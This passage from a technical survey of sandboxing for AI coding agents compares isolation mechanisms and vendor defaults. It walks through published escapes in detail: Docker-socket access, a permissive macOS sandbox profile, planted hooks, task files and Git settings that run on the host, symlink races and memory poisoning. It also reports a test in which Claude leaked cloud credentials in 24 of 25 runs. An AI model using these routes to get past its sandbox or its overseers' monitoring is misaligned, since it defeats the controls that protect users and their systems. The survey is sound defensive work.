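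gVisor puts another layer in between. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes it as a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, intercepting a container's system calls and handling them itself. An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor controls that program, but usually needs a second flaw to control the host. It runs only on Linux.

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides up the physical hardware, separates it from the host. To escape, even an attacker with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in a channel such as a shared folder. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls this the strongest separation of the options it compares.

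This order assumes that each mechanism is set up sensibly. A virtual machine does not protect a developer's keys if the developer mounts the folder containing them inside it.

### Confining commands or the whole agent

A harness can stay outside the sandbox and put each shell command inside, or the user can put the harness in the sandbox as well. Claude Code's built-in sandbox takes the first approach. Anthropic's documentation lists what it leaves outside:

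- Built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run within the harness and follow its permission rules. A sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool.
- Local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other software, run with the user's full access.
- Hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, also have full access.
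- So do various helpers, such as the language servers that analyse code and the monitors that some plugins install.

Codex has a similar division. OpenAI says its permission profiles cover local commands but not MCP servers, connectors or browser control.

Anthropic leaves the built-in tools out of the sandbox on the grounds that they don't start arbitrary programs, so permission rules are enough. That holds only if the tools have no bugs. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes such a bug in Antigravity, Google's coding editor. The editor's file-search tool passed text from the model to another program without checking it properly, so an attacker could use a search to run code. The flaw bypassed Secure Mode, the product's strictest setting, which was supposed to keep all commands in a sandbox. Checking the text properly would fix the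 bug, but confining the whole editor would have limited the damage even with the bug in place.

Anthropic offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that puts all of Claude Code under the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits. A container or virtual machine can also hold the whole agent. But the harness then shares the boundary with untrusted code, and it needs things an attacker would want, including its own login and a connection to the model's provider. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a user runs Codex in a development container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

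A container around the agent works well with a tighter sandbox around each command. Anthropic requires a boundary around the whole agent when Claude Code runs with approval prompts turned off, because the command sandbox alone leaves too much unprotected.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of its three main agent products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. It can't reach the user's computer, so most of the security work went into protecting Anthropic's systems and isolating customers from one another. The drawbacks are that Claude can't access the user's own files and its workspace disappears after the session.

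Claude Code needs both approval prompts and a command sandbox. It launched with only the prompts, which covered changes, commands and network access. Anthropic added the sandbox when users began approving requests without much attention. The product still relies on its users being developers who can judge a shell command when asked to approve one.

Cowork is for general office work, so Anthropic chose to run the agent in a virtual machine whose limits don't depend on how the user answers permission prompts. The machine runs Linux and can access only the workspace the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings. Anthropic describes six isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained full control of the system inside.

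In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. This had a security advantage over Claude Code, which has a process outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get that process to make an exception. Cowork had no such process. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why.

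Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and kept running code inside the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach. That seems fair for code, but Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, which arguably gives up more security. The servers had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, had broken when it updated, and sometimes had to connect to databases on the host. On the host, they are ordinary programs with the user's permissions, and an injected instruction could still lead the agent to misuse them. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which servers to allow.

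### Antigravity's allow-by-default profile

In July 2026 Pillar Security published a series of escapes from coding agents' sandboxes. Most were file-access problems, in which the host later ran files the agent had written, but two concerned the boundary itself.

A Seatbelt profile can deny everything by default and list what to allow, or allow everything by default and list what to deny. Antigravity's profile allowed everything by default. Lisichkin showed why this is dangerous on an operating system with as many features as macOS. A macOS service opens applications on request, and anything it opens runs outside the requesting program's sandbox. Apple has a safeguard against sandboxed programs using this service to launch files they have just created. Antigravity's profile didn't block an operation that defeats the safeguard, so a sandboxed command could run code with the user's full permissions.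 Apple had fixed a flaw of this kind in 2023, but the fix didn't help under a profile this permissive.

The attack worked only with Secure Mode off, the command sandbox on and commands set to run without approval. Lisichkin argues that people choose these settings when they turn on a sandbox so they can stop approving commands. He demonstrated the attack with a direct prompt, but instructions hidden in a README could presumably trigger it too, since the sandbox responds the same way whoever supplied the text.

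Google accepted the report as a valid vulnerability but lowered its severity because an attacker would have to trick the user or get the user to trust a repository containing an injection. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists no fix. Google's second condition seems fairly easy to meet, since developers routinely open other people's repositories.

Forbidding the one operation would stop this attack but would not address any other omissions. Lisichkin's fix is to deny everything by default and allow only what the agent needs, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule from 1975. He admits this is tedious, because a missing permission can make a program hang for no obvious reason.

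### The Docker socket

Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI used sandbox profiles that denied everything by default, but Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, escaped all three through Docker, the most widely used software for running containers.

Docker works through a background service with administrator rights. Other programs send it requests through a socket, a connection point that looks like a file. Anyone who can use the socket can ask for a container that shares any folder on the host. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) equates access to the socket with root (full administrator) rights on the host. On a Mac, the service runs inside a virtual machine, but that machine can access the user's home folder.

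With network access turned on, the three sandboxes let the agent reach Docker's socket, so it could use Docker to read and change files that the sandbox blocked it from accessing directly. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, with Docker's service in place of the compiler.

The vendors gave three different answers to nearly the same report:

- Cursor rated the problem high severity and changed its sandbox, after which Lisichkin could no longer reproduce the attack.
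- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It said that its current permissions block such sockets unless the user explicitly allows one.
- Google's Gemini CLI team said the documentation already described the risk, so this wasn't a bug.

Pillar's overview of the series marks the Docker finding as fixed, but the advisory it cites is Cursor's alone.

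OpenAI's defence is only partly convincing. According to its documentation, the list of permitted sockets is a setting of the network proxy, which is off by default, and turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted direct access. A developer who enables only network access may therefore not get the protection OpenAI described. However, Codex keeps network access off by default, so the developer has to loosen the sandbox before this can happen.

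Claude Code wasn't among the three products, but it has the same problem. Docker commands don't work inside its sandbox, and the documented solution is to run them outside it, with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that allowing access to the Docker socket effectively gives access to the host. On Linux, Claude Code can block such sockets only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter. Google tells users who run Gemini CLI inside a container with sandboxing enabled to share the host's Docker socket with that container, which undoes much of the protection the outer container would have provided.

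Developers who need containers can give the agent a separate Docker service. Docker offers this as a small virtual machine with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker, so the agent's requests never reach the host's Docker service.

Neither of the two attacks Lisichkin found used a kernel bug. In both cases the sandbox left a powerful service within reach, and a stricter policy would have blocked the attack. A virtual machine would have stopped both attacks mainly because the host's services aren't inside it. The attacks therefore support a narrower conclusion than Lisichkin's view that a sandbox sharing the host's kernel is the wrong design for agents. Anthropic has similarly found its hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp dependable, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed.

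Pillar sells monitoring for this kind of activity and Anthropic sells the products it was describing, so neither is a neutral judge of how often each layer fails. Still, both found the problems in newer, custom-built parts. A developer choosing a sandbox should probably worry first about what the policy permits and which services remain reachable. Separate kernels matter more for someone running code from strangers, who could realistically face an attacker with a kernel exploit.

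### What the products confine by default

The table gives the defaults in the vendors' current documentation, including Cursor's *Run Modes*. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the limits apply only after the user enables the sandbox.

| Product | Is the sandbox on? | Can read | Can write | Network | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, local | Yes | Most of the disk | Workspace and temporary folders | Off | MCP servers, connectors, browser control |
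| Claude Code, local | Only if the user enables it | Most of the disk | Workspace and a temporary folder | No domain until approved | Built-in tools, MCP servers, hooks |
| Cursor, local | Yes, for shell commands that can run in it | Most of the disk | Workspace and temporary folders | A list of common development sites | MCP calls, web fetches and commands that need more access |
| Gemini CLI, macOS | Only if the user enables it | Most of the disk | Project folder | Open | Services on the host |
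| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Yes, on GitHub's servers | The repository | Its temporary environment; pushes to one branch | A list of common package sources | The firewall omits MCP servers and setup steps |

GitHub's agent differs most from the others because it runs in its own temporary environment instead of on the developer's machine. According to a separate GitHub page on risks, a person must also review the agent's work before it enters the main project. GitHub still warns that a sophisticated attack may get past the firewall.

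The four local products protect files much better against changes than against reading. An injected instruction can usually get a sandboxed command to read access keys elsewhere on the disk, and only the network limits then prevent theft. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile also leaves the network open, so all three of Willison's conditions for theft still hold with the sandbox on. The profile does prevent an agent from deleting files outside the project. TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* reports that Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to individual users on free and consumer plans in June 2026. Google (2026) still supports it for business licences and paid API keys.

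In October 2026, Cursor added a stricter setting that makes the agent ask before reading outside the workspace. Claude Code and Codex have comparable options, but users of all three products have to find these settings themselves.

The products also behave differently when the sandbox fails. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, though an administrator can make it stop instead. Anthropic's default lets people keep working, but someone who once enabled the sandbox may assume it is still active. Anthropic's documentation includes a short test that users can ask Claude to run to check that it is.

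### What isolation costs

Process sandboxes add little delay, while containers take time to start and virtual machines take longer. Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines for Cursor on macOS because of their startup time and memory use. They rejected containers because containers run only Linux programs, and a developer building a Mac application needs Mac tools. On Linux, the slowest part of starting Cursor's sandbox was finding and hiding the files the user wanted ignored.

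Broken tools are probably the larger daily problem. Ordinary builds and tests often need unexpected permissions. Under Claude Code's sandbox, the test runner Jest can hang because of a file-watching tool it uses, and several command-line tools written in Go can fail to verify secure connections on macOS. Most database clients can't connect because they don't use the proxy that carries the sandbox's traffic. For many of these problems, the documented remedy is to run the tool outside the sandbox, so each fix leaves less of the agent's activity confined.

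Sandboxes can also interfere with each other. Bubblewrap often can't set itself up inside a container, so Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case. Anthropic says to use this mode only if the container already provides enough isolation. For Codex, OpenAI advises turning off the inner sandbox and relying on the container.

The agent needs to know what the sandbox restricts. Cursor's engineers found that their agent kept retrying a command the sandbox had blocked. It recovered much better after they changed the error messages to name the restriction that blocked the command and sometimes recommend asking for more access. At the time of their post, about a third of requests on supported systems ran with the sandbox.

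Windows has been the hardest system to support. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recounts that Codex had no Windows sandbox when he joined its engineering team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. None of the built-in options suited a coding agent:

- AppContainer expects an application to know in advance what it will need.
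- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the developer's real tools and missing from the Home edition of Windows.
- Integrity labels mark files and programs as more or less trusted. Labelling the workspace as low-trust would have let Codex write there, but it would have let every other low-trust program write there too.

OpenAI's first Windows sandbox limited file changes reasonably well, but it restricted the network through settings that a program could ignore. The final design creates separate Windows accounts for the agent's commands and uses the firewall to block all outgoing traffic from one of them (InfoQ, 2026). Setting it up requires administrator rights, which some users don't have on their work computers, so OpenAI keeps the weaker version as a fallback.

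Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox uses the integrity labels that Wiesen rejected, and Google warns that the changed labels stay on the files after the session ends. Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows. Claude Code can do the same, but it has no command sandbox when it runs directly on Windows.

Strong isolation also hides the agent's activity from security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which looks for suspicious activity on employees' computers. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The software runs on the host, where the whole virtual machine appears as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but it concedes that this isn't live monitoring. If an injected instruction makes the agent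 damage files in the shared workspace, the security team may learn the cause only when somebody reads the logs.

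## Which files should the agent be able to read and change?

An agent that reads too much can leak private material (a loss of confidentiality), and one that writes too much can corrupt something that people or programs rely on (a loss of integrity). The default sandboxes on developers' machines restrict writing much more than reading.

### What open reading exposes

Wide read access is convenient because compilers and test runners load libraries and settings from all over a computer. It also lets a hijacked command read the source code of other projects, personal documents and files that hold access keys. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so its sandbox blocks only the files a user or administrator has named. The University of Vermont tells its staff that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

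Blocking the network reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Whatever a command prints enters the model's context and so goes to the model's provider. A hijacked agent could also copy a key into a project file, and the developer might later publish that file with the rest of the project.

Users can narrow the default read access. One Claude Code setting stops sandboxed commands from reading the home directory and other folders that hold user files, with some exceptions, including the workspace. OpenAI gives an example Codex profile that denies access to the whole disk, then allows the workspace and a minimal set of system folders. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* suggests allowing necessary reads outside the workspace only while the sandbox starts up.

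Hiding individual files is less dependable than denying whole folders. On Linux, Codex looks for files that match a deny pattern before the sandbox starts, and it may search only to a set depth, so it can miss a matching file further down. *Sandbox .cursorignore bypass*, a user's report on Cursor's forum, describes a case where Cursor hid a file from sandboxed commands, but they could still read the version stored in the project's Git history. This is a single report, but Git does keep its own copy of everything a developer commits. A developer who has ever committed a password should replace it, because hiding the current file leaves the old copy in place.

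### Project files that run outside the sandbox

Limiting writes to the workspace protects system programs, other projects and the startup files in the home directory, but the agent can still affect the host. Cohen and colleagues call this an imaginary boundary, because programs outside the sandbox read project files and act on them with the user's full permissions. An agent can get code to run on the host without breaking any sandbox rule by leaving a file that one of those programs will execute.

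Four of the seven escapes that Pillar Security published in July 2026 worked this way. In each, a sandboxed agent followed a planted instruction and wrote the file, and as a result the attacker's code ran with the user's permissions.

| Product | File the agent wrote | Program that ran it later | When it ran | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python program in a project environment | The editor's Python extension | When the extension looked for copies of Python | Fixed |
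| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | The editor's Git extension | When the extension inspected the new repository | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A hook file in Claude Code's format | Cursor's hook engine | At the end of the agent's turn | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A task file | The editor's task runner | When the user reopened the project | Unpatched in July 2026 |

The first case involves virtual environments, which are folders that give a project its own copy of Python and its libraries. Cursor comes with a Python extension that runs each copy it finds to check its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, explains that blocking writes to the usual folder names would not have stopped the extension from running a copy the agent had changed, because the extension recognises an environment by its contents, whatever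 the folder is called. He recommends turning off the automatic search or stopping the agent from creating or changing the files that make up an environment. The second option would interfere with normal Python work, which includes setting up environments.

Git's settings file can name helper programs for Git to run, so Cursor's sandbox already blocked writes to that file's usual location. But Git lets a repository keep its settings in a folder with a different name, and Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, found that the sandbox didn't block writes there. Cohen recommends that the sandbox identify the folder Git is using and protect it. He also recommends that the editor disable helper programs when it inspects a new repository, and preferably ask the user before trusting a repository the agent created. This second fix would still help if the sandbox's developers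 had overlooked some other feature of Git.

Cursor accepted hooks written for Claude Code, and according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, it could run them without dedicated approval from the user. Cursor rated the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10 in its advisory. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) says that Cursor should at least ask the user before running a hook, and show the command and its source file. He would prefer hooks to run in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, which would limit the damage even if the user approved a bad one.

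Antigravity's file-writing tools refused to write to files with certain sensitive names, including some in the editor's settings folder. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, found that the list of names left out the file that defines tasks. Antigravity is built on the editor VS Code, which can run a task automatically when someone opens a project, and a task written to that file ran outside Antigravity's Secure Mode. Google considered the attack difficult to exploit and did not patch it, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The attack requires the user to reopen the project, but developers do that often.

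Adding the task file to Antigravity's list would stop only this particular attack. Lisichkin notes that even a list of permitted files controls only what the agent writes, and he wants editors to stop automatically running configuration that an agent wrote. That is a better fix for the editor, but it requires a record of who wrote each file, which is easily lost. If the developer commits the file and a colleague downloads the project, nothing tells the colleague's editor that an agent wrote it. NVIDIA warns that one poisoned hook file can affect everyone who clones the repository. So lists of protected files are still worth having, even though they will be incomplete.

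Some files can't go on any such list because the agent's job is to change them. A developer who asks for a new test will probably run it, possibly in an ordinary terminal with full permissions. For this reason, OpenAI advises treating changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive. The developer can read the changes before running the tests, run the tests inside the sandbox, or do both.

### Settings that were missing, or that loaded too early

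Claude Code had a similar flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that the Linux sandbox made one project settings file read-only but did not protect a second one if it was missing when Claude Code started. Because the folder was writable, malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add hooks that would run on the host the next time the user started Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

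The cause is partly technical, because Bubblewrap protects a file by mounting a read-only version over it, which requires something to exist at that path. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the Linux sandbox creates an empty, read-only placeholder at each protected path that has no file yet, and removes it when the command finishes. If something kills the session first, the placeholders remain and can prevent Claude Code from saving the user's settings. OpenAI says that Codex protects two of its configuration folders when they exist as directories. Claude Code had trouble because its protection also depended on the path already existing, but this doesn't show that Codex has an exploitable flaw.

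In other cases the dangerous settings were in the project from the start. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which code ran before the user had answered. In the simplest one, a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file contained a hook. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, so the hook ran before the trust question appeared.

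This attack needed no prompt injection, because the harness ran the hook before the model had read anything. A command sandbox wouldn't have stopped it, since hooks run outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the harness wait until the user accepts the folder before reading or running its configuration. Anthropic also recommends treating the opening of a project like a request from the internet. The fix doesn't protect users who routinely accept folders without considering whether to trust them, because the hook still runs once they accept.

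### Paths and the files they lead to

Most file rules refer to a path, such as the location of a settings file. The operating system acts on whatever file it finds there, and that may not be the file the rule's author had in mind. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, describes several ways in which the two can differ:

- A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another path. A link inside the workspace can lead to a file outside it.
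- A hard link is a second name for the same file. Neither name is the original, so following links doesn't reveal the other one.
- macOS usually ignores the difference between capital and small letters in file names. A rule that distinguishes them can miss a file that other programs will open anyway.
- Renaming a folder moves everything in it to a new path. Files that were harmless under the old name may be settings under the new one.

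Commey cites research by the security firm Wiz in which six released coding assistants followed a symbolic link in the project and wrote to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval prompts showed the link's name, so users saw what looked like a change to a project file.

Anthropic advises following any symbolic links first and then checking the resulting path. This stops a simple redirection, but another process can replace a folder with a link after the check and before the program opens the file, so the program opens a different file from the one that was checked. Security researchers have known about this gap for decades. A coding agent makes it easier to exploit because an attacker can have the agent create the links and start the process that swaps them.

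### Binding permission to the file itself

Commey built a prototype for macOS called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), which gives permission to a particular file instead of a path. The agent can't open project files itself. It sends each request to a separate program called a broker, which works as follows:

1. The broker follows any links to find the real file and confirms that it is inside the workspace. It records the file's inode number, which identifies a file on the disk whatever its name is.
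2. It applies its rules to the real path, ignoring capital letters. A request to read a harmless-looking link to a password file therefore counts as a request for the password file.
3. To read the file, it starts at the workspace folder and opens one folder at a time, refusing any symbolic link. It then compares the inode number of the file it has reached with the one it recorded, and stops if they differ.
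4. If the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts it in a sandbox generated from the same rules. That program can't start others, so it can't leave something running that swaps files during a later request.

Hard links need separate treatment because the broker can't easily find a file's other names. Reading a file with more than one name requires a person's approval, and the broker won't start any program while the workspace contains such a file.

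Commey tested ZTAC against 74 scripted attacks, on the assumption that the attacker already controlled the agent completely. For each attack, the test checked whether the attacker had achieved the goal, for instance by looking for a stolen marker or running the planted file as a developer would. The comparison systems were a list of permitted tools and the same list combined with a command sandbox like those in current products. The table gives the number of successful attacks:

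| Type of attack | Attacks | Tool list | Tool list and command sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Files left for other programs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Forged requests, misused approvals and direct action by the agent process | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 |

The command sandbox made no difference to files left for other programs, which fits Pillar's findings. The attacks also included imitations of 10 publicly reported incidents, including all four cases above. The command sandbox stopped four of these, while ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for a person to review.

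The totals make the command sandbox look somewhat worse than it is. It had no defence against the 21 attacks in the last category, many of which assume that the attacker controls the harness as well as the model. Without those attacks, 35 of 53 got past the command sandbox and two got past ZTAC. The tested sandbox also had no protected paths inside the workspace, while Claude Code and Codex now have some.

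ZTAC held 14 of the 74 attacks for human review, and the test counted these as contained because nobody approved them. If a tired reviewer had approved them all, up to 16 attacks could have succeeded, including the two that did. Those two disguised a secret in traffic to a permitted address, which file rules can't prevent once the agent has read the secret.

Commey also removed defences one at a time. Applying the rules to the requested name instead of the real file let five more attacks succeed. Removing the file rules from the sandbox around programs let seven more succeed. A separate test swapped a folder for a link at the critical moment. The swap worked in all 10 trials when both the folder-by-folder opening and the ban on starting other programs were absent, but never when either was in place.

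The protection considerably limited the work an agent could do. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven complete workflows. It couldn't create a virtual environment or run a build that starts other programs, as most large builds do. The command sandbox completed everything. ZTAC's delay was a smaller problem, at about 4 milliseconds for a simple request and an extra 18 milliseconds to run Python.

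Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, tried them on one small Python project and used scripts in place of a real agent. The experiment is good evidence that checking the actual file stops attacks that get past a check of its name, but it doesn't show that developers could use ZTAC for everyday work. Moving the design to Linux would take more work, because Landlock can't block individual files inside a folder it has allowed.

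Commey's mistakes also show how hard this is to get right. He found eight flaws in ZTAC while building it, and seven were mismatches between a name and the thing it referred to. In one, the sandbox protected files inside a sensitive folder but didn't stop a program from giving another folder that name. The fix protects the folder's name as well as its contents.

### Protected paths, read-only folders and disposable copies

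After confining writes to the workspace, the most useful file rule is to protect the configuration inside it. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing Claude Code's own settings, hooks and skills, the settings folders of common editors, and Git's hooks and configuration. Users can't exempt individual paths and can remove the protection only by turning off file isolation altogether. Codex makes the Git folder read-only and also protects the real folder if Git keeps it elsewhere, a case Cursor's rule missed. Codex's rule also stops sandboxed commands from committing changes, because a commit writes to that folder.

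These rules can interfere with ordinary work, such as merging two versions of a project. In Claude Code's sandbox, a merge can fail if it has to replace a protected file, and Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. It is safer for the developer to do the merge. Claude Code's file-editing tools follow permission rules instead of the sandbox's rules, and Anthropic says that the mode that bypasses permission prompts does so even for writes to protected paths.

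NVIDIA recommends a stricter rule, under which the agent can never change its own configuration, even with the user's approval. Anyone who wants a change has to edit the file by hand. This is inconvenient for developers who like the agent to maintain its own setup, but it prevents an injected instruction from getting a change approved by making the request look routine.

Folders the agent only needs to read should be read-only. Anthropic's Cowork lets a folder be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option guards against accidental deletion, but it doesn't by itself stop the agent from overwriting a file with nonsense.

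A disposable copy protects the original project as well. The agent works on a separate clone in a container or virtual machine, and the developer takes back only the changes that pass review. Copying the whole folder back would also copy any planted settings, which could run when the developer opens the folder in an editor on the host. A Git worktree, a second working folder attached to the same repository, provides less separation. Claude Code lets commands in a worktree write to most of the original repository's Git folder so that commits work.

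NVIDIA recommends discarding the environment after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, perhaps weekly for a virtual machine. This removes secrets and code left over from earlier projects, so a later attacker has less to steal.

### Memory and instruction files

A harmful instruction can survive the rebuild if it is in a file the developer keeps. Coding agents load project instruction files at the start of each session, and some also save notes for later ones. If an injected instruction gets the agent to write the attacker's text to one of these files, that text enters the context every time the harness loads the file. Anthropic calls this persistent memory poisoning and expects the risk to grow as agents keep more information between sessions.

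The model only has to read the poisoned text for it to work, so no program outside the sandbox needs to run it. An agent in a session with no network access might save an instruction that has no effect until a later session has access to the internet or to more valuable files. Blocking the original source of the injection at that point would not help.

Claude Code protects most of the user's configuration folder from sandboxed commands, but Anthropic's list of protected paths doesn't name CLAUDE.md, a project's instruction file. A team can add CLAUDE.md to the files that commands may not change and set a matching permission rule for the editing tools. The agent can write any suggested instructions to a separate file that the harness doesn't load, and a person can copy over the ones worth keeping.

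Anthropic suggests that more products use a classifier to check saved material when a session starts. A classifier will miss some injected instructions, particularly those phrased like ordinary project advice. After a suspected injection, it is more reliable to restore the memory and instruction files from a version saved before the attack than to search them for the harmful sentence.

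## How can an agent use credentials without holding them?

A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to another system. Coding agents need credentials for ordinary work, such as downloading a private library or sending finished changes to GitHub. It is simplest to let the agent use the credentials already on the developer's machine, but a hijacked agent can then copy them.

### Where secrets sit

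Malware authors know where to look. In May 2026 the source code of Shai-Hulud, malware that steals secrets from developers and spreads through software packages, appeared on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that it checks more than 100 file locations and also copies the environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. The main places are these:

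| Place | What it often holds | What a thief could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables and project `.env` files | Service keys and database passwords | The services and their data |
| SSH key files | Keys for logging in to other machines | Servers and code repositories |
| Cloud settings | Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud logins | Servers, stored files and further secrets |
| Package-registry settings | Tokens for npm (JavaScript) or PyPI (Python) | The developer's published packages |
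| Cached logins | The token saved by GitHub's command-line program | Repositories the developer can use |
| Shell history and AI-tool settings | Keys once typed or pasted | Whatever those keys open |

A program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts, so denying reads of folders that hold keys doesn't protect credentials stored in those variables. The harness has to remove those variables separately.

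The same secret also tends to be stored in several places. According to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the security firm GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines hit by an earlier Shai-Hulud attack. Each working secret appeared in eight places on average, and 44 per cent of the machines held more than 10 secrets. These machines had all been compromised, so they may not be typical of developers' laptops, but the figures suggest that hiding one well-known file will often leave another copy of the secret exposed.

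A sandbox restricts only the processes inside it. Someone who has copied a key can use it from another computer, and deleting the sandbox doesn't cancel the key. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 64 per cent of the secrets that leaked in 2022 still work. The Hacker News explains that many teams don't replace keys because doing so can break live systems that depend on them.

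The damage can also spread to people who never used the agent. Shai-Hulud uses stolen GitHub tokens to add malicious files to the victim's repositories, and stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. In some cases it installs a program that checks every minute whether the victim has cancelled a stolen token, and deletes the victim's home folder if so. The victim in those cases has to remove the program before cancelling the token.

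### The February 2026 phishing exercise

In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The credentials were in the file where Amazon's tools normally keep them. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows that this prompt worked reliably, but not how often such prompts work in general.

Because the instruction came from the user, there was little for the model's defences to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed it too. It concludes that only limits in the environment would have worked, either a file boundary around the credentials or a network rule that blocked the upload regardless of the reason for it.

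When the team shared the prompt on Slack during the investigation, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and might pick it up. The team added a unique marker to the discussion so that it would notice if one did.

Hiding the credentials file would have prevented the theft, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing any legitimate work in the cloud account. An agent that needs the account must be able to use the credential without reading it.

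### Adding the key outside the sandbox

A credential-injecting proxy does this by keeping the secret on the host and adding it to requests as they leave. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one such proxy, which works roughly as follows:

1. A command in the sandbox prepares a request to a service such as GitHub. Where the key should go, it has nothing or a meaningless placeholder.
2. The request goes to a proxy outside the sandbox.
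3. The proxy checks whether the user has approved a stored secret for that destination.
4. If so, the proxy gets the secret from the host, writes it into the request and forwards the request to the service.
5. The proxy passes the service's answer back to the sandbox.

If an injected instruction makes the agent print all its environment variables, the attacker gets only the placeholder. Sending the placeholder to an attacker's server doesn't expose the real key either, because the proxy substitutes the key only in requests to approved destinations. Cloudflare (2026) offers the same arrangement for sandboxes on its own servers.

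Encryption complicates the fourth step. Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the service, so an ordinary proxy can see a request's destination but can't add anything to the request. Anthropic describes two solutions. The proxy can decrypt the request, add the key and encrypt it again, but then the programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can be given a tool, such as an MCP server, that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. This avoids the decryption, but someone has to build or install a tool for each service.

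SSH keys work differently, because the holder proves they have the key by signing a message with it. Docker can forward signing requests to a program on the host. Code in the sandbox can get signatures from that program, but it can't read or copy the key.

Secrets can still get into the sandbox by other routes. For example, a service might repeat the key in an error message. Docker's proxy masks some secrets in responses, including in a few common encodings, but Docker warns that it can't recognise every form. An agent's own interactive sign-in can also write credentials inside the sandbox, according to Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents*. A developer who signs in that way bypasses the proxy, perhaps without noticing.

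The host also has to protect whatever supplies the secret. Docker can run a command on the host to fetch a key when the proxy needs it. Docker tells users to keep the command's program and any code it loads out of folders the sandbox can write to, so that a hijacked agent can't change what the host runs.

### The Git proxy in Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. The session has to download the user's code from GitHub and push its changes back. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how the session does this without holding the user's GitHub token. Git inside the virtual machine sends its request with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose. A proxy outside the machine checks the credential and the request, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. If someone stole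 the limited credential, it would identify the session to Anthropic's proxy, but GitHub wouldn't accept it.

The proxy originally also checked the branch, a separate line of changes within a repository. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, from July 2026, states that a session could push only to its current working branch. An injected instruction could therefore put bad code on that branch but couldn't push it straight to the main branch, which projects usually release from.

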